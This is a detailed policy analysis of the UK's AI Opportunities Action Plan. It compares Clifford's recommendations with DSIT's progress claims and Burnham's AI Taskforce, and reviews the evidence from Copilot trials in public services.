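The AI Opportunities Action Plan was a set of 50 recommendations that Matt Clifford wrote for Starmer's government. DSIT published it on 13 January 2025. A year later DSIT reported, without defining "met", that it had met 38 of the 50. A minister gave Parliament much the same figure in May 2026. Outside observers thought regulation had moved most slowly. Burnham's government has continued several of the plan's programmes and put more money into some, but it does not appear to have said whether the plan is still its strategy.

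### Clifford's plan and the government's reply

Peter Kyle commissioned the plan in July 2024, according to the UK Parliament's *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response* (2025). Clifford chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency at the time.

In the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, Clifford made 30 recommendations on what he called the foundations: computing power, data, skilled people and regulation. Another 19 covered the use of AI in public services and businesses. The last, in its own section, was to create a unit to back British AI companies. Clifford wanted Britain to be "an AI maker, not an AI taker", and thought this would require an active industrial policy like Japan's and Singapore's in the 1960s.

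He argued that investing too little was riskier than investing too much. If AI progress slowed, Britain would still benefit from existing models, better infrastructure and more trained people. If progress continued, a country with no stake in advanced AI would have to accept decisions made elsewhere. The argument is stronger for data and skills, which are useful either way, than for computers, which become outdated within a few years.

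The government responded to each recommendation on the day the plan was published. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan Government Response* (2025) shows that it agreed with 47 and partially agreed with two. Those two concerned a library of British media for training AI and visas for graduates of leading foreign universities. Clifford also wanted copyright law to make it easier to train AI on existing works, but the government said only that it had launched a consultation. A minister still told the Lords in June 2025 that the government was "accepting all 50 recommendations", according to Westminster Brief, which republishes parliamentary debates.

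Some recommendations marked "agree" also came with weaker commitments than the word suggested. Clifford asked for a centrally funded service to spread successful AI pilots, but DSIT agreed only to "scope the development" of one. It gave a single reply to six recommendations on data, promising more details by the summer. The ODI, an institute that works on better access to data, complained that it was unclear where the money for the plan's proposed public investment would come from. Ministers later settled some of this in the 2025 Spending Review.

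### Computing power, data centres, data, skills and investment

The table shows progress on the main commitments outside public services by the first half of 2026. The figures come from DSIT's January progress report on the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, the infographic published with it, and the 10 June update to the UK government's *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan* (2026).

| Commitment | Goal | Public money | Latest official position |
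|---|---|---|---|
| Public computing power for AI | 20 times more by 2030 | £2 billion | 21 exaFLOPs, against a target of 420 |
| AI Growth Zones | At least one quickly, then more | £5 million per zone for local AI adoption | Five zones chosen |
| National Data Library | At least five valuable public datasets | Over £100 million | Guidelines published and a first call for proposals |
| AI skills | 10 million workers trained by 2030 | £187 million for TechFirst, a wider technology skills scheme | 1.7 million short courses completed |
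| Sovereign AI Unit | A British stake in the most advanced AI | Up to £500 million | Fund launched and first company backed |

**Computing power.** According to the infographic on the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, public computing capacity rose from 2 exaFLOPs (billion billion calculations a second) in 2024 to 21 in 2025. The 2030 target is 420, 20 times the 2025 figure, so nearly all of the expansion is still to come.

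Most of the first increase probably came from Isambard-AI, a supercomputer that opened at Bristol in July 2025. When the government replied to Clifford, it already expected researchers to start using the machine within months, so the plan had little to do with it. DSIT next planned to increase supercomputer capacity at Cambridge sixfold by spring 2026 and to spend up to £250 million on cloud computing.

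Clifford estimated that by 2030 each pound spent on AI chips would buy eight times as much computing power. At those prices, 20 times the capacity would cost about two and a half times as much as the original. But he also assumed that AI's computing needs would grow fourfold every year, or about a thousandfold over five years. A twentyfold increase would give British researchers much better machines but still leave them far behind the leading companies. Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, seemed to accept this in January 2026, when she said that Britain "shouldn't try to outrun the US or China" on data centres, according to The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?*.

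Growth Zones offer data centre developers faster planning decisions and easier access to electricity. The government proposed the first at Culham in Oxfordshire, with a data centre that would start at 100 megawatts and might grow to 500. By January 2026 it had added zones in North Wales, South Wales, Lanarkshire and the north-east of England.

DSIT credited the five zones with £28.2 billion of investment and more than 15,000 jobs. Much of this was probably still only promised, since DSIT's tasks for 2026 included taking the zones "from designation to delivery". It set up a delivery unit to help developers get power, planning permission and customers.

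Electricity may be the hardest of these to obtain. In April 2026 OpenAI paused Stargate UK, its British data centre project. European Business Magazine's *The UK Just Launched a £500m AI Fund* presents the pause as a sign that energy costs and regulation were putting off investors. McGee's assessment for the trade body techUK, *The Industrial Strategy* (2026), found early progress on the government's wider technology plan encouraging, with the "notable exception" of electricity support for digital infrastructure.

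DSIT's progress report named two projects that had begun to open up important public datasets. One was a store of curriculum material to make AI tools for teachers more accurate. The other was the Health Data Research Service, which will give researchers a single secure way to access health records. The government and Wellcome, a medical charity, have committed up to £600 million to the service, but it appointed its chief executive only in January 2026. A separate marketplace for digitised cultural works, which partly met Clifford's proposal for a library of British media, was in a pilot with 12 institutions, including the National Archives and the Natural History Museum.

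**Skills.** Clifford wanted Britain to train tens of thousands more AI professionals by 2030. The government's main target was instead to give 10 million workers basic AI skills, largely through free courses from technology companies. Both aims are reasonable, but an introductory course does not qualify an office worker to fill a vacancy for an AI engineer.

The official figures also count courses rather than people, and some workers may have taken several. Even if every course went to a different person, at 1.7 million a year the total would not reach 10 million until 2031. The government did more for specialists through its Spärck scholarships, which pay for hundreds of master's students at nine universities; Clifford had suggested starting with 100. The government also set up the headhunting team he wanted, which helped AISI grow to more than 100 technical staff.

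**Sovereign AI.** The Sovereign AI Unit began work in DSIT in 2025 under the venture capitalist James Wise, according to the OECD's *UK Sovereign AI Unit* (2026). In its first year it gave researchers and start-ups computing time and put £8 million into a dataset for drug discovery. Kendall (2026) launched the unit's investment fund on 16 April at Wayve, a British self-driving company, saying it would help more British AI companies compete globally. The fund takes stakes of between £1 million and £10 million and gives companies free use of public supercomputers, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). By June the fund had made its first equity investment, in Callosum, an AI infrastructure company.

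Stakes of this size suit start-ups but are too small to create a rival to OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Clifford had wanted "national champions" at the frontier of AI and recommended concentrated bets. British AI companies raised £6 billion from investors in 2025, 12 times the value of the whole fund, so some founders may value the computing time more than the money.

### What did "met" mean?

DSIT published its count on 29 January 2026, along with an online dashboard showing progress on each action. It counted 38 actions as delivered, or 76% of the plan. The latest official figure is from 20 May, when, according to Hansard, a minister told the Commons that the government had delivered 75%. The minister was probably rounding the January figure, which would mean the total had not changed in almost four months.

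In its progress report, DSIT claimed to have "met our commitments against" 38 of the actions. This wording suggests that it judged itself against its own replies of January 2025, which were often easier to satisfy than Clifford's recommendations. If so, where DSIT had committed only to scope a new service, it could have counted the action as met without setting the service up.

Whether the recommendation on AISI had been delivered depends on the definition. Clifford asked the government to keep supporting the institute and help it grow, and ministers did so with £240 million in the 2025 Spending Review. But in their reply they had also promised to consult on a law covering the most powerful AI models, and said they intended to give AISI a legal basis. It still had none when Burnham took office. DSIT could therefore call this action finished by Clifford's standard, but not by its own. In the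 progress report it mentioned neither the promised law nor copyright reform.

Independent commentators were less impressed than ministers. Lewis Silkin (2026) gave the government "a solid C; perhaps even a B minus" and noted that it had met only half of the recommendations on regulation. Hersey (2026), in *In UK’s plan for AI-fueled growth*, also concluded that the government had made the least progress on regulation. Li, in *The AI Action Plan and Britain’s Narrowing Path for Sustained Growth*, dismissed the official response to the anniversary as "a predictable flurry of reassurance". City AM's *‘Ambition and delivery are not aligned’* reported that private money had arrived, but that it was less clear that the rest of the system was keeping up.

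None of these is an audit, and Lewis Silkin and Hersey both worked from DSIT's own figures, so their agreement about regulation is weaker evidence than two separate investigations would be. But it fits what the government reported. One of Clifford's main ideas was the regulatory sandbox, which lets companies test a product under supervision when the normal rules would get in the way. By January 2026 the government had only asked for evidence on an economy-wide sandbox. By June it had started a version for legal services, which could advise companies on existing rules, and was planning a bill that would let ministers change the rules temporarily.

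The count also gives every action the same weight, whether it is publishing guidelines on releasing government data or expanding public computing power twentyfold. A department that finished the easy actions first could complete three-quarters of the total with most of the expensive work still to do, so the figure is a poor measure of how much of the plan's economic benefit had been achieved.

### Who was in charge of delivery?

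DSIT was responsible for most of the plan. Kyle set up the AI Opportunities Unit there to track progress across government and report to him regularly. Other departments led or shared some of the actions. The education department, for example, worked on skills, and Kyle and the energy secretary chaired a council on how to power data centres. Clifford also pushed the plan forward while he was an adviser in No. 10.

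This arrangement gave the plan an obvious owner, which had been one reason for moving the digital teams to DSIT. Its weakness was that DSIT both did much of the work and announced how much was finished. The No. 10 data science team built the dashboard, so another part of government had some involvement.

By the end of 2025 ministers were treating the plan as the national AI strategy. When an MP asked that December what the government was doing to create one across all departments, Narayan cited the Action Plan.

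### The plan under Burnham

It is unclear whether the AI strategy that the Taskforce directs is still Clifford's plan. On 30 July, nine days after Burnham abolished DSIT, an OECD analyst called the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* the UK's "central AI strategy document" in a new entry in the OECD's database. That outside description does not commit Burnham to the plan.

The government's actions since July suggest that it is keeping much of the plan. Narayan's listed responsibilities still include Growth Zones, public computing power and Sovereign AI. Clifford had also recommended appointing "AI champions" from industry to write adoption plans for their sectors. The government published those plans in June, and the web page for the Cabinet Office's *AI Champions’ AI Adoption Plans* (2026) was updated on 16 November.

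The October Budget increased funding for two of the plan's commitments. John Healey, Burnham's chancellor, gave the Sovereign AI Fund another £60 million and AISI another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Koopman (2026) reports in *Budget 2026* that the Budget contained a total of more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms.

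But Healey's priorities differed from Clifford's. Clifford had written mainly about growth and treated safety largely as a way to earn the trust that growth depends on. More than £400 million of the new money was for security, including AISI, better defences against cyberattacks, and a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. Healey also promised an approach that "doesn't leave workers behind" and £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs.

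In June, the day after Starmer announced his resignation, McGee called for stability and certainty in technology policy. Burnham has provided some by continuing to fund the programmes. He has been less clear about the 12 actions that DSIT had not met in January. The AI Opportunities Unit used to report on them to the technology secretary, a post that no longer exists, and the government has not said who will report on them now.

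## How do the Taskforce's goals for public services and adoption compare with the plan's?

The Taskforce and the Action Plan have much the same aim for public services, which is to get AI into everyday use. Clifford explained how in recommendations specific enough to check. Burnham gave the Taskforce wider goals, including growth in "every postcode", but his government does not appear to have published a target, a deadline or a budget for any of them. The Taskforce does have better access to the Prime Minister than DSIT's adoption teams had.

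### Scan, Pilot, Scale

Clifford found that AI often worked well in public services but was used only on a small scale. A hospital could have a useful tool that staff at the hospital in the next town had never heard of. In the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* he proposed a method called "Scan, Pilot, Scale" to fix this, and wanted DSIT to help other public bodies "move fast and learn things".

Scanning means working out what AI can do and matching it to problems worth solving. Clifford wanted an AI lead for each of the Starmer government's five missions, its long-term goals in areas such as growth and health. The leads would start with the needs of a service's users. A technical team would follow new developments for every department. Officials would also meet AI companies regularly to learn which products were coming and to explain what the government might buy.

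In a pilot, a department tries a tool on a small scale, evaluates it properly and publishes the results. Clifford thought departments needed a consistent way of deciding whether to build a tool, buy one or run a competition. They would have a central team to make prototypes, and a place to experiment that already had data, AI models and computing power. To attract specialists, he wanted the government to pay at least 75% of the private-sector rate and give technical staff a route into the senior civil service.

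He also wanted to change how the government buys AI. Departments would get small sums for pilots quickly and face more checks only as the spending grew. The government would pay start-ups for each round of a competition they got through. A small company may not survive months of unpaid bidding, which a large supplier can treat as a normal cost.

Scaling means extending a successful pilot to other organisations, sometimes nationwide. Clifford recommended a central service with its own funding to do this, so that one hospital's lack of budget would not stop a good tool from spreading. He also wanted national tenders for services that many separate bodies run, which was the closest the plan came to the buying power of the Vaccine Taskforce. His example was the AI Diagnostic Fund, which gave £21 million to 12 imaging networks covering 66 NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals in England.

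Several other recommendations were meant to make tools easier to share. Clifford wanted common technical foundations that could handle tens or hundreds of millions of interactions with the public. Departments would have to make their systems work together, write code that others could reuse and publish it where possible. A council could then adapt another council's software instead of paying for its own. An "AI Knowledge Hub" would collect guidance, results and case studies for both companies and public bodies.

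He borrowed one idea from Amazon, where Jeff Bezos made every team open its data and functions to other teams' software through APIs, the standard connections between programs. If the government did the same for planning paperwork, companies could build tools that connect directly to it.

### What DSIT promised in reply

The UK government agreed to all 12 of the Scan, Pilot, Scale recommendations in January 2025, with DSIT responsible for each, but for ten of them the only date it gave was for an update. DSIT said it would "scope" options for national tenders and "explore" options for the common technical foundations. Its reply on hiring left out Clifford's figure for pay. Clifford wanted to make reusable code mandatory, but DSIT promised it "whenever appropriate". He also advised the government to use its position as the largest customer to shape the AI market, and DSIT replied only that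 it would "procure smartly from the AI ecosystem".

The replies also included some quick tasks. DSIT said it would expand one or two pilots and release their code, expand an AI tool for the public, run events where programmers work on the missions, test the Knowledge Hub and appoint the mission leads. Anyone could check whether DSIT had done these things, but completing them would not show whether services had improved. Clifford's recommendations had the same weakness. For example, he cited an estimate that AI assistants could free up to 20% of an employee's time but did not make it a target.

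DSIT later added more precise goals for particular tools. In its January 2026 progress report on the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, it said it wanted an AI tool to halve the time councils spend on the simplest planning applications. It planned regional trials of the tool by May 2026 and a national expansion in 2027. It expected to offer every council Extract, which turns old planning documents into usable data, by spring 2026. AI tutoring tools could support up to 450,000 pupils on free school meals.

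The planning target is the best of these because applicants would notice if it were met. The others are about how many councils or pupils a tool might reach, and a tool can reach every council without saving anyone much time.

DSIT also changed how it bought AI. It created "AI Accelerator Tenders", meant to produce tools that work across a whole region within six months. Companies could approach the government through i.AI, which took on the scanning job.

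Before the government created the Taskforce, it already had an AI adoption programme, the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars, and a team at GDS to run it. The UK government's roadmap for modern digital government describes the programme as a way for public-sector teams to test real uses of AI and learn how to expand the good ones. Gould and Saanumi (2026), who worked on public-sector AI adoption at GDS, called it "a portfolio approach" in *What we learned from the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme*. They were planning its next phase in June, a month before Burnham abolished DSIT.

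### Adoption by private companies

Clifford wrote that AI adoption could add £400 billion to the UK economy by 2030. The government cannot make a private company use AI, so his recommendations here were mostly about advice, local help and regulation.

Clifford wanted the government's Industrial Strategy to set out where AI could make each important industry more productive and what was stopping companies from using it. The AI champions would write adoption plans for industries such as life sciences and financial services. Local business groups and trade bodies would help smaller companies, which often have no staff who know much about AI. He also suggested working through supply chains, where a large manufacturer might, for instance, help its suppliers adopt the same tools.

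In its reply, the government gave most of this work jointly to DSIT, the Treasury and the business department. By January 2026 it had published the Industrial Strategy and appointed eight champions. It had also committed £150 million to six programmes for AI and other technology, and £40 million to new robotics centres and an existing scheme for manufacturers. BridgeAI, which offers companies guidance, funding and expertise, was due to expand and help thousands of businesses before the end of the Parliament.

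Ministers were still adding to this programme six weeks before the reorganisation. At an AI adoption summit on 8 June, Kendall (2026) said the government was "determined to win for Britain on AI" (*Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit*). Reeves, then chancellor, promised an adoption plan for financial services (*Chancellor Rachel Reeves speech at the AI Adoption Summit*). She was especially interested in "agentic payments", in which an AI agent pays for things on a customer's behalf.

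Clifford focused on regulators because unclear rules can stop a company from using AI even when the technology works. He gave medicine as an example of a sector where poor regulation could hold back adoption. He wanted the government to pay for regulators to learn about AI, tell them to support safe innovation, and set up more sandboxes for products such as drones and driverless vehicles. Every regulator would have to publish a yearly account of how it had helped, including how long it took to issue guidance and decide on licences.

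Clifford suggested a much stronger measure in case this was not enough. A new central body could license trials of AI products that a sector's normal rules would forbid, and would take on the legal liability if something went wrong. This would remove regulators' main reason for caution, which is that they get blamed for accidents but get little credit for successful products. It would also make taxpayers responsible for risks that companies chose to take.

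Clifford had wanted to require the yearly reports from all regulators, but the government agreed only to "request" them from those with significant AI work. In the January progress report, DSIT said regulators would publish plans and begin reporting annually. It also listed two funds for regulators, worth £3.6 million and £8.9 million. The medicines regulator was preparing to test AI assistants that help doctors with notes and suggest diagnoses.

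In the same report, DSIT said it wanted Britain to be the "fastest adopting AI country in the G7", the group of seven large advanced economies. It set no date for this goal and did not say how it would measure it. The fastest adopter could still use less AI than other G7 countries if it started far behind them.

### What Burnham asked the Taskforce to do

The Cabinet Office's July release, still the fullest account of the Taskforce's goals, lists them as transforming public services, leading AI adoption across the public sector and spreading growth across the country. Burnham said in the release that he wanted AI to power "a new industrial revolution that drives good growth in every postcode". Narayan said the government would "reindustrialise with AI", which presumably means using AI to rebuild British industry.

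The first two goals continue the plan's work, although the Cabinet Office did not say what a transformed service would look like. For a hospital, it could mean shorter waiting lists or doctors spending less time typing. These outcomes need different tools, and a hospital could easily achieve the second without the first. Officials would know which to work on if they had a target.

Most public sector workers, including nurses, teachers and police officers, are not civil servants. The Taskforce's job would be far easier if it concentrated on the civil service, but most people deal with the state mainly through hospitals, schools and councils.

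Burnham has also used the phrase about postcodes outside AI policy. Computer Weekly reported that in July, outside 10 Downing Street, he promised a 10-year plan for Britain and said he would take power "into every postcode in the land". He also spoke of "using public procurement to back British industry". The UK government's fact sheet describes No. 10 North as the "engine room of devolution and good growth in every ...", and DBIST as working on new industries as part of the "reindustrialisation agenda". The Taskforce therefore shares its regional and industrial goals with No. 10 North and DBIST.

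Narayan's later remarks explain his outlook more than his goals. He told The Sunday Times that people were "right to be worried" about AI's effect on jobs, and that Britain should develop its own technology instead of depending heavily on other countries, according to Eastern Eye's *Britain must shape AI future, not rely on others, says Kanishka Narayan*. PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026) reported that in October he argued the government needed a middle ground between "boomerism" and "doomerism". He did not specify in either remark what the Taskforce expects of hospitals or councils.

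### The goals side by side

| | Action Plan | Taskforce | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Routine use of AI in public services and companies, and a stronger British AI industry | Transform public services, lead public-sector adoption, spread growth to "every postcode" | Mostly continues, with more weight on regions and industry |
| How specific the target is | 19 recommendations on adoption, mostly tasks; DSIT later set goals for some tools | No published target | Less specific |
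| Deadline | Mostly 2025, often only for an update; 2026 and 2027 for some tools | No published deadline | Dropped, or not yet replaced |
| Money | Sums for particular programmes, no single adoption budget | No published budget | Unclear |
| Responsible body | DSIT for most of it | The Taskforce for the public sector, DBIST for companies | Split in two |
| Means of making departments comply | Central funding, shared tenders, technical standards, persuasion by the technology secretary | Access to Burnham, Romeo's authority over officials, Narayan's place at Cabinet | More political weight, fewer practical tools |

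Comparing the targets is a little unfair to the Taskforce, because Clifford was writing a plan and the Cabinet Office was announcing a new unit. Burnham's government might still publish its own goals or tell the Taskforce to meet Clifford's. But the Taskforce is supposed to carry out the national strategy, and officials elsewhere need to know what they are expected to do under it.

*The Adoption Decade* (2026), a report by the business lobby group CBI and the consultancy Oliver Wyman, makes the useful proposal that the country judge AI adoption by "the difference it makes to people's lives" rather than by the number of pilots. Most of Clifford's recommendations on public services would fail this test, since a department could complete them without any patient or claimant noticing, but DSIT's planning target would pass. The Taskforce has so far published nothing that could be tested this way.

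### What is new, and what has dropped out

Regional growth is a less new goal than Burnham's language suggests. Clifford had already argued that AI adoption could reduce gaps between richer and poorer regions. DSIT had promised to work with local government and put AI into Local Growth Plans within a year, and had set aside money for local adoption in each AI Growth Zone. Burnham has made regional growth one of the main purposes of AI policy, whereas Clifford covered it in one of his 50 recommendations.

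No. 10 North could help the Taskforce with this goal, since it now handles local growth policy that used to belong to the Treasury and the housing department. But the July fact sheet does not describe any joint work between No. 10 North and the Taskforce.

They will need local knowledge, because AI will affect some places much more than others. An expert quoted in the University of Salford's *Expert comment Andy Burnham appoints UK's first dedicated AI minister* said the areas least prepared for AI are often the most exposed to it, and wanted Narayan to give councils data about their own job markets and support to act on it. This would be a more practical start than a promise about postcodes, because a council that knows which local jobs are at risk can plan training around them.

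Bill Mitchell, a fellow of BCS, told Penketh that support for turning research into products should reach the whole country and "not just the Golden Triangle" of London, Oxford and Cambridge. Vallance's other job is to promote growth between Oxford and Cambridge. He can do both jobs, but companies in places such as Sunderland or Swansea may worry that he will put that region first.

The Taskforce will not reach every postcode through public services either. The governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run their own hospitals and schools, so the Taskforce would need their agreement to introduce a tool there.

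The emphasis on reindustrialisation is newer, and it could change how the government buys AI. Clifford wanted to encourage suppliers "from the UK and around the world", and to write contracts that made them adopt better technology as it appeared. Burnham wants public spending to back British industry. If the best tool for a job centre came from an American company and a British rival was nearly as good, Clifford's approach would probably favour the American tool and Burnham's the British one. Buying British might build a stronger industry over time, but benefit claimants would have the weaker tool in the meantime. The Taskforce needs a rule for such cases, because otherwise each buyer will decide for itself.

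The AI minister's place at Cabinet is also new, although Narayan has less authority there than Kendall had. DSIT had already relied on contact with Cabinet ministers. Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025) records that when an MP asked in December 2025 about putting AI into public services, Ian Murray replied that the technology secretary "regularly engages with Cabinet colleagues" on it. Narayan can have the same conversations, with support from Vallance, who has direct access to the Prime Minister.

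In its July announcements, the government did not mention the plan's "Scan, Pilot, Scale" approach, the mission leads, the aim of leading the G7 or the work with regulators. It may not have abandoned any of them, since the GDS teams that test and build AI tools still exist and are now in DCMS.

### Getting departments to cooperate

Neither Clifford nor Burnham gave anyone the power to order a department to use AI. Clifford relied mainly on making adoption cheaper and easier through central money, shared tools and faster buying, which is the help a department needs when it cannot afford a tool. Burnham has relied on seniority. Pressure from the Prime Minister is more likely to work on a department that can afford a tool but does not want to change.

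Individual departments remain responsible for AI adoption in their own sectors, according to Dods Political Intelligence, and this limits how much pressure the Taskforce can put on them. For example, the health secretary would have to answer for a tool that harmed a patient, even if the Taskforce had argued for it.

Responsibility for technical standards, another way to influence departments, has moved away from the Taskforce. A member of the House of Lords argued in Computer Weekly's *The departmental deckchairs have been shuffled* that GDS built its authority by being close enough to the centre of government to impose standards on departments that would otherwise ignore it. In DCMS, the member argued, GDS can only try to influence them.

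This is a fair worry, but GDS has lost less than the article implies, because it had already left the Cabinet Office in 2024 and the July changes moved it from DSIT to DCMS. Still, DSIT had the official title of digital centre of government and a secretary of state who cared a great deal about technology, while DCMS also has to look after museums, broadcasting and sport.

Clifford's scaling service might be the most useful part of his plan for the Taskforce to revive. With its own fund, the Taskforce could offer to pay for the first year of a proven tool in any hospital that agreed to publish the results. This would give hospitals a reason to cooperate that did not depend on Burnham's attention. The Treasury would have to provide the money, and the Taskforce would have to show that a tool worked before paying for its wider use.

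### Who helps companies?

DBIST, not the Taskforce, is responsible for AI adoption by companies, according to the minister's official page, *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*. This division is sensible because a business ministry knows more about companies than a unit in the Prime Minister's office does. But Burnham also promised growth when he launched the Taskforce, and most growth has to come from companies.

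Suppose a small engineering company in Wigan wants to use AI to find faults in its products. It might get advice from BridgeAI or the scheme for manufacturers, both of which probably now belong to DBIST. No. 10 North is responsible for growth policy in the area. The Taskforce hasn't announced a programme for the company, even though the Taskforce's success depends partly on whether thousands of companies like it adopt AI.

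If they do not, it would be hard to say who had failed. The Taskforce could say that DBIST was responsible for companies, and DBIST could say that the Taskforce set the strategy. Narayan would have to answer for both without controlling either budget.

The division also affects the part of the plan where Clifford wanted the public and private sectors to help each other. A hospital that tests an AI tool and publishes the results gives private clinics useful evidence, and a large public contract can help a young company grow and sell elsewhere. These benefits go partly to people outside the hospital, so a manager with a tight budget has little reason to pay for them. DSIT could consider the effects on both the hospital and the companies, which was one of Munby's reasons for keeping the work together. Now the Taskforce would get credit for improving the hospital, while any benefit to the company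 would count towards DBIST's goals.

Narayan could reduce this problem by giving the two bodies a shared target, such as the number of smaller British companies that win a public AI contract and then sell the same product to private customers. Officials in both would then have a reason to design the contracts together. He would need Haigh and Reynolds to agree.

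## What does the evidence show about AI in public services so far?

Most civil servants who have tried an AI assistant are happy with it and believe it saves them time. But the three main government evaluations of 2025 and 2026 do not show that departments did more work or spent less money as a result. The Taskforce also inherits problems that predate AI, including outdated computer systems, scattered data and a shortage of technical staff. These make it hard to spread even a good tool beyond its first users.

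### Three trials of Microsoft Copilot

The largest trials tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. It drafts text, summarises documents and meetings, and searches a user's files.

The Government Digital Service (GDS) ran the biggest trial, across 12 public organisations, in the last three months of 2024. According to its *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), 20,000 employees took part and 7,115 answered a survey near the end. Respondents estimated how much time Copilot saved them each day by choosing from a list of ranges. GDS took the middle of each range, counted "more than an hour" as 60 minutes, and calculated an average saving of 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year. About 17% of respondents noticed no clear saving.

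GDS had no comparison group and could not find out how people used any time they saved. Its survey probably also overrepresented keen users. Only 2% of respondents had never used Copilot during the trial, yet about 20% of all licence holders had not used it in the previous month.

The Department for Work and Pensions, which runs benefits and job centres, tried harder to make a fair comparison. It gave Copilot licences to 3,549 head office staff between October 2024 and March 2025. DWP (2026) compared the survey answers of 1,716 of them with those of 2,535 colleagues without licences, who worked at similar grades and in similar parts of the department. Both groups reported how long they spent on eight routine tasks, such as writing emails and summarising research. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the department estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day.

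The estimate was only 10 to 12 minutes before the analysts adjusted for people's interest in AI. They explained that AI enthusiasts may spend longer on these tasks anyway, so an unadjusted comparison would hide part of the benefit. That is plausible, but the department measured interest in AI after staff had been using Copilot for months. If using Copilot had increased that interest, the adjustment could have distorted the result.

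It is also unclear what the 19 minutes refers to. It looks like an average for each task, not a total for the day, because the department estimated daily savings of 26 minutes on searching for information, 25 on emails and 24 on summarising, which add up to 75 minutes. But saving 19 minutes on each of eight tasks would total about two and a half hours, which is hard to believe when only 30% of users said they saved more than an hour.

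The Department for Business and Trade, which became DBIST, came closest to measuring the work itself. It issued 1,000 Copilot licences, about 30% of them to randomly chosen staff, and analysed 300 diaries covering a week of use. For each task, people recorded how long it took with Copilot and guessed how long it would have taken without it.

The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) then corrected these claims in a way the other two trials did not, by counting time as lost if someone had discarded Copilot's output or had done the task only because Copilot was available. The average saving on data analysis fell from 2 hours per task to 0.6, and a saving of 1.5 hours on making images became a loss of 0.5 hours.

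The department also watched 11 people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without. A second analyst marked the results without knowing who had used Copilot. Copilot users summarised reports more accurately and in under 13 minutes, compared with almost 42 for the others. They wrote emails only 13 seconds faster. They made slides much faster but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, while the others scored 5. In Excel, Copilot users were slower and less accurate.

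Eleven people are too few to establish how well Copilot performed on any task. But the diaries showed a time saving on data analysis while the observers' timings showed a loss, which is a good reason to check users' own estimates of their speed.

| | GDS | Work and Pensions | Business and Trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences | 20,000 | 3,549 | 1,000 |
| Main evidence | 7,115 survey replies | 1,716 survey replies from users | 300 diaries and 11 observed workers |
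| Comparison group | None | 2,535 staff without licences | Five observed workers and six interviewees |
| Time saved | 26 minutes a day | 19 minutes a day, probably per task | From 1.3 hours saved to 0.6 hours lost, depending on the task |
| Main weakness | Users' own estimates, with nothing to compare them with | No random selection and no survey before the trial | Very few observed workers |

The three results are not independent, because both departments also took part in the GDS trial. All three evaluations tested Copilot as it was in late 2024 and early 2025, and AI models have improved a great deal since then. A new trial would probably find fewer mistakes in spreadsheets, but it would still need a proper comparison group and a measure of the work done.

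### Output on the front line

The Department for Work and Pensions gave no Copilot licences to job centre staff during its trial, so the trial did not test whether the tool would help people who spend the day with claimants. Better front-line evidence comes from hospitals. The NHS Innovation Accelerator's *TORTUS AI* describes a trial of a tool that listens to medical consultations and writes the notes. The trial covered nine NHS sites and more than 17,000 patient encounters. Doctors in accident and emergency saw 13% more patients per shift.

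That is a measure of output that patients would notice. But the article promotes the product. Doctors may also see more patients because more arrive, so the result depends on how well the researchers matched shifts with the tool to shifts without it.

Official reports more often count how much a tool has been used. Gould and Saanumi wrote in June 2026 that AI had summarised more than 150,000 meetings in the probation service, and that the AI Diagnostic Fund had supported millions of scans. The number of meetings summarised doesn't measure whether probation officers have become better at keeping people out of prison. Gould and Saanumi also wrote that the fund had helped reduce waits for diagnostic results, which is more informative because it describes an effect on patients.

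### The £45 billion figure

DSIT's *State of digital government review* (2025) estimated that the public sector was missing out on more than £45 billion a year in "savings and productivity benefits". This is ministers' best-known claim about technology in government, and Kyle gave the figure to Parliament in January 2025.

The estimate covers digitisation in general, not just AI. DSIT expected the benefits to come mostly from simplifying processes, automating manual work with AI, moving people to cheaper online services and catching more fraud. The estimate combines money the government would no longer have to spend with extra work it could get done for the same money, and a chancellor can spend only the former on something else.

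DSIT described the £45 billion as the 4% to 7% of public spending that the government could gain through "full potential digitisation". £45 billion is 4% of about £1.1 trillion, roughly what the British state spends in a year, so DSIT seems to have used the bottom of its range. Its executive summary does not explain how DSIT reached the percentages, how much the government would have to invest first or how long this would take. The figure is therefore an estimate of what a fully digital state might gain, not a forecast of what current programmes will save.

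Departments' own plans are much smaller. Dunton (2026) reported in *Treasury calls in private sector to help departments scale up AI use* that they had identified annual efficiency gains of £13.8 billion by 2028–29, only part of which would come from technology. The comparison is rough because DSIT's estimate also covers councils and other local bodies, but the gap is very large.

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state*, published on 3 June 2026, listed "hype" as one of four barriers to digital government and used the "supposed" £45 billion saving as its example. The committee argued that such claims weaken the government's case and "confuse and demoralise civil servants". It also thought such claims lead people to believe that ministers reward optimism more than honesty or results.

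This criticism seems fair. A large estimate can help a minister win money for new systems, but it does harm when officials have to act as if the savings were coming. The committee also found that the government had no clear plan for its "truly digital state" and no overall measures of progress. Without those measures, nobody could tell how much of the £45 billion had been saved.

Six weeks after that criticism, the National Audit Office was still referring to the £45 billion that the government expected to save, according to *Cabinet Office and HM Treasury urged to 'up their game'* (Dunton, 2026). The auditors said the government would need better workforce planning to achieve those savings.

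### From minutes to money

If each of 100 people in an office saves 26 minutes a day, together they save about 43 hours, nearly as much as six people work in a day. That doesn't necessarily mean the office could manage with six fewer staff, because the time is spread across all 100 people, probably in short gaps between other tasks.

To turn this time into cash, managers would have to share the work of six people among the other 94 and cut the six posts, perhaps by not replacing people who leave. They could also spend less on overtime or contractors. Otherwise, the wage bill stays the same and the AI licences are an additional cost.

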